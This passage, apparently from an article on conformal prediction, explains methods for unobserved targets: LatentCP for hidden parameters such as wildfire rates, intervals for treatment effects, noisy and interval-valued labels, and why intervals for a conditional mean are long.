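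The method requires a loss that never rises as λ increases, which rules out some natural choices, such as the share of an answer's claims that are false. Suppose an answer has a false claim with a confidence of 0.8 and a true one with a confidence of 0.6, so the share is 50%. A stricter filter removes the true claim and raises the share to 100%, and a still stricter one leaves nothing. If the loss can rise with λ, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit.

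One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it's wasteful if the loss goes up and down a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only stability, meaning roughly that adding one example hardly changes the chosen setting. Monotonic losses always have this property, and some others have it approximately.

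### Parameters that nobody observes

In all these cases, someone can look up the target for the calibration examples, but some targets can't be looked up. A fire service may know how many wildfires broke out in a district but not the underlying rate at which fires start there, since a district with a high rate can have few fires for four years by chance.

Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, presented a method for such hidden parameters, called LatentCP. Each case has an input x, a hidden parameter θ and an observed outcome Y. The analyst must know the forward model, which gives the distribution of outcomes for every possible θ and x. The analyst doesn't need to know how θ varies from case to case, which a Bayesian would have to specify or estimate. The method has two steps:

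1. Use split-conformal prediction on the observed outcomes to build a set C(x) with an error rate β, chosen in advance and smaller than α.
2. Keep every θ whose forward model puts a probability of at most β/α outside C(x).

To prove that this works, let R be the probability that the new case's true parameter puts outside C(X). Averaged over everything random, R is just the probability that the outcome falls outside the set, so its expected value is at most β. The method drops the true parameter only if R is greater than β/α. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

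β/(β/α) = α.

So the set of parameters contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.

We can apply this to the quality of an exam answer if we assume that experts' marks are normally distributed around the quality with a standard deviation of 4. As before, the model's prediction of the quality has a standard error of 3 marks. The table shows the intervals for a 90% target with unlimited calibration data, in marks either side of the prediction. The last column shows the size of the smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold.

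| β | Interval for the mark | Probability allowed outside | Interval for the quality | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8.5 | 90% | 13.6 | 11 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 50% | 9.8 | 19 |
| 1% | 12.9 | 10% | 7.8 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 16.5 | 1% | 7.1 | 999 |

A smaller β widens the interval for the mark but makes the test of each candidate stricter, and here the best β is about 0.02%. The sets are conservative because Markov's inequality allows for the worst case. With β = 1%, the interval contains the quality 99% of the time, and an analyst who could observe the quality would need only 4.9 marks either side.

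Zheng and colleagues tune β on separate data. They also combine several values of β. To do this, they divide the probability outside each set by its β, average the results, and keep θ if the average is at most 1/α. In three of four simulated settings, combining values was no better than using the best single β. In the fourth, a contrived example with three possible outcomes, it made the set 28% smaller.

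LatentCP reached its 90% target in all eight simulated settings. Methods that estimate the distribution of θ, or that guess a value of θ for each calibration case and treat it as known, often fell short. In one setting the outcome depended on θ², so no data could distinguish θ from −θ. A method that picks one of the two will often pick the wrong one, whereas LatentCP includes both in its set or excludes both. Its sets were larger than those of a method that was given the true parameters, especially where different parameters led to similar outcomes.

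The real example used 1,689 large Californian wildfires from 1984 to 2023 and assumed that fire counts follow a Poisson distribution. It calibrated on 2008 to 2015 and tested on 2016 to 2023. Tuning β made the sets 11% smaller on average, but the experiment couldn't check coverage because nobody knows the true rates. The guarantee would fail if fire conditions changed between the two periods, or if fires cluster more than the Poisson model allows. The method depends heavily on the forward model. In the biased expert example, if marks are always 8 too low and the model doesn't include this, the interval for the quality is in the wrong place.

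### Treatment effects and uncertain labels

The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without it. Only one of these outcomes happens, so no calibration patient has a known effect. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) found eleven papers that apply conformal methods to this problem.

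One approach covers the two outcomes separately. Treated patients provide calibration scores for the outcome with treatment, and untreated patients for the outcome without it. If each interval has 95% coverage, both contain their outcomes with probability at least 90%. Suppose a patient's health score would be between 60 and 80 with treatment and between 50 and 70 without. The effect is then between −10 and 30. The range is wide because it allows for any relationship between the two outcomes, which cannot be determined from any data.

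Treated patients usually differ from the rest. If doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, severe cases are overrepresented among the treated. Weighting corrects this by counting each treated severe case 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild case 1/0.2 = 5 times. Memmesheimer and colleagues list three assumptions behind such corrections. First, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Third, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare. Randomized trials meet the third condition by design. In ordinary hospital records, doctors may have noticed something they didn't write down, and the calibration data can't be used to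 check whether they did.

Uncertain labels are often easier to handle. Suppose 5% of the recorded diagnoses in a dataset are wrong, and a set contains the recorded diagnosis with 90% probability. The set can miss the true diagnosis only if it misses the recorded one or the record is wrong, so it contains the true diagnosis at least 85% of the time. Coverage of the true diagnosis is often higher, because wrong labels tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. Guaranteeing the full 90% requires knowing more about how the errors arise.

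If specialists disagree about a scan, there may be no single true label, so the analyst has to choose what the prediction set should cover. Scoring the label of one randomly chosen specialist gives a guarantee about the next label chosen that way. Scoring the majority vote gives a guarantee about the majority vote. Scoring the worst-fitting of the specialists' labels gives a guarantee about all their labels at once, but makes the sets larger.

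The same approach works for outcomes known only as ranges, such as a job advertisement that offers £30,000 to £40,000. *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* uses a score under which a set succeeds only if it contains the whole range. The actual salary is somewhere in the range, so a set that contains the range also contains the salary. This requires no assumption about where in the range salaries tend to lie or why an employer gives a range, but it again makes the set wider.

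### Why intervals for a conditional mean are long

A doctor may care less about one patient's outcome than about the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome of patients with exactly the same record. Without further assumptions, an interval for this mean generally can't be shorter than an interval for a single outcome, even though an average has less noise.

Suppose half of all patients recover, every patient's record is unique, and the records don't help to predict who recovers. Each patient might have a 50% chance of recovery, or half might be certain to recover and the rest certain not to, with no visible pattern. Because each record has only one outcome, the data look the same in both cases.

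In the second case, a new patient's conditional mean is either 0 or 1, and the data don't help us guess which. An interval that contains only one of these values covers the conditional mean half the time. If a share p of the intervals contain both, coverage is at most p + (1 − p)/2, so 90% coverage requires p to be at least 80%. A method that works for every distribution must therefore return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 80% of the time. The two cases produce indistinguishable data, so the method must do the same in the first case, where every patient's conditional mean is 0.5.

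This also applies to LatentCP. When half of the patients recover, β is below 10%, and there is enough calibration data, its set of outcomes contains both recovery and failure. Whatever the recovery probability, the outcome is certain to fall in that set, so the method keeps every probability from 0 to 1.

The problem is worse if outcomes have no upper limit, because then no finite interval can be relied on to contain the mean. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome of a billion adds 1,000 to the mean, but a sample of 1,000 patients would almost never include such a case.

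Short intervals for the conditional mean become possible if inputs repeat. If 400 patients share the same record and half of them recover, the usual interval for the recovery rate extends about five percentage points either side. Short intervals are also possible if the mean changes smoothly, so that similar patients can substitute for identical ones, or if the analyst knows the distribution of the noise. The average effect of a treatment on patients with a given record is a difference between two conditional means, so a short interval for it requires one of these conditions as well as the causal assumptions.

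| Unobserved target | What the calibration data contain | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden parameter, such as a fire rate | One outcome for each case | The forward model is correct |
| Effect of a treatment on one patient | The outcome with or without treatment | No interference between patients, some chance of either option, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
| True label | A label that may be wrong | A limit on the errors, or a model of how they arise |
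| Outcome within a range | The range | The range contains the outcome |
| Conditional mean | One outcome for each case | Repeated inputs, a smooth mean or a known noise distribution |
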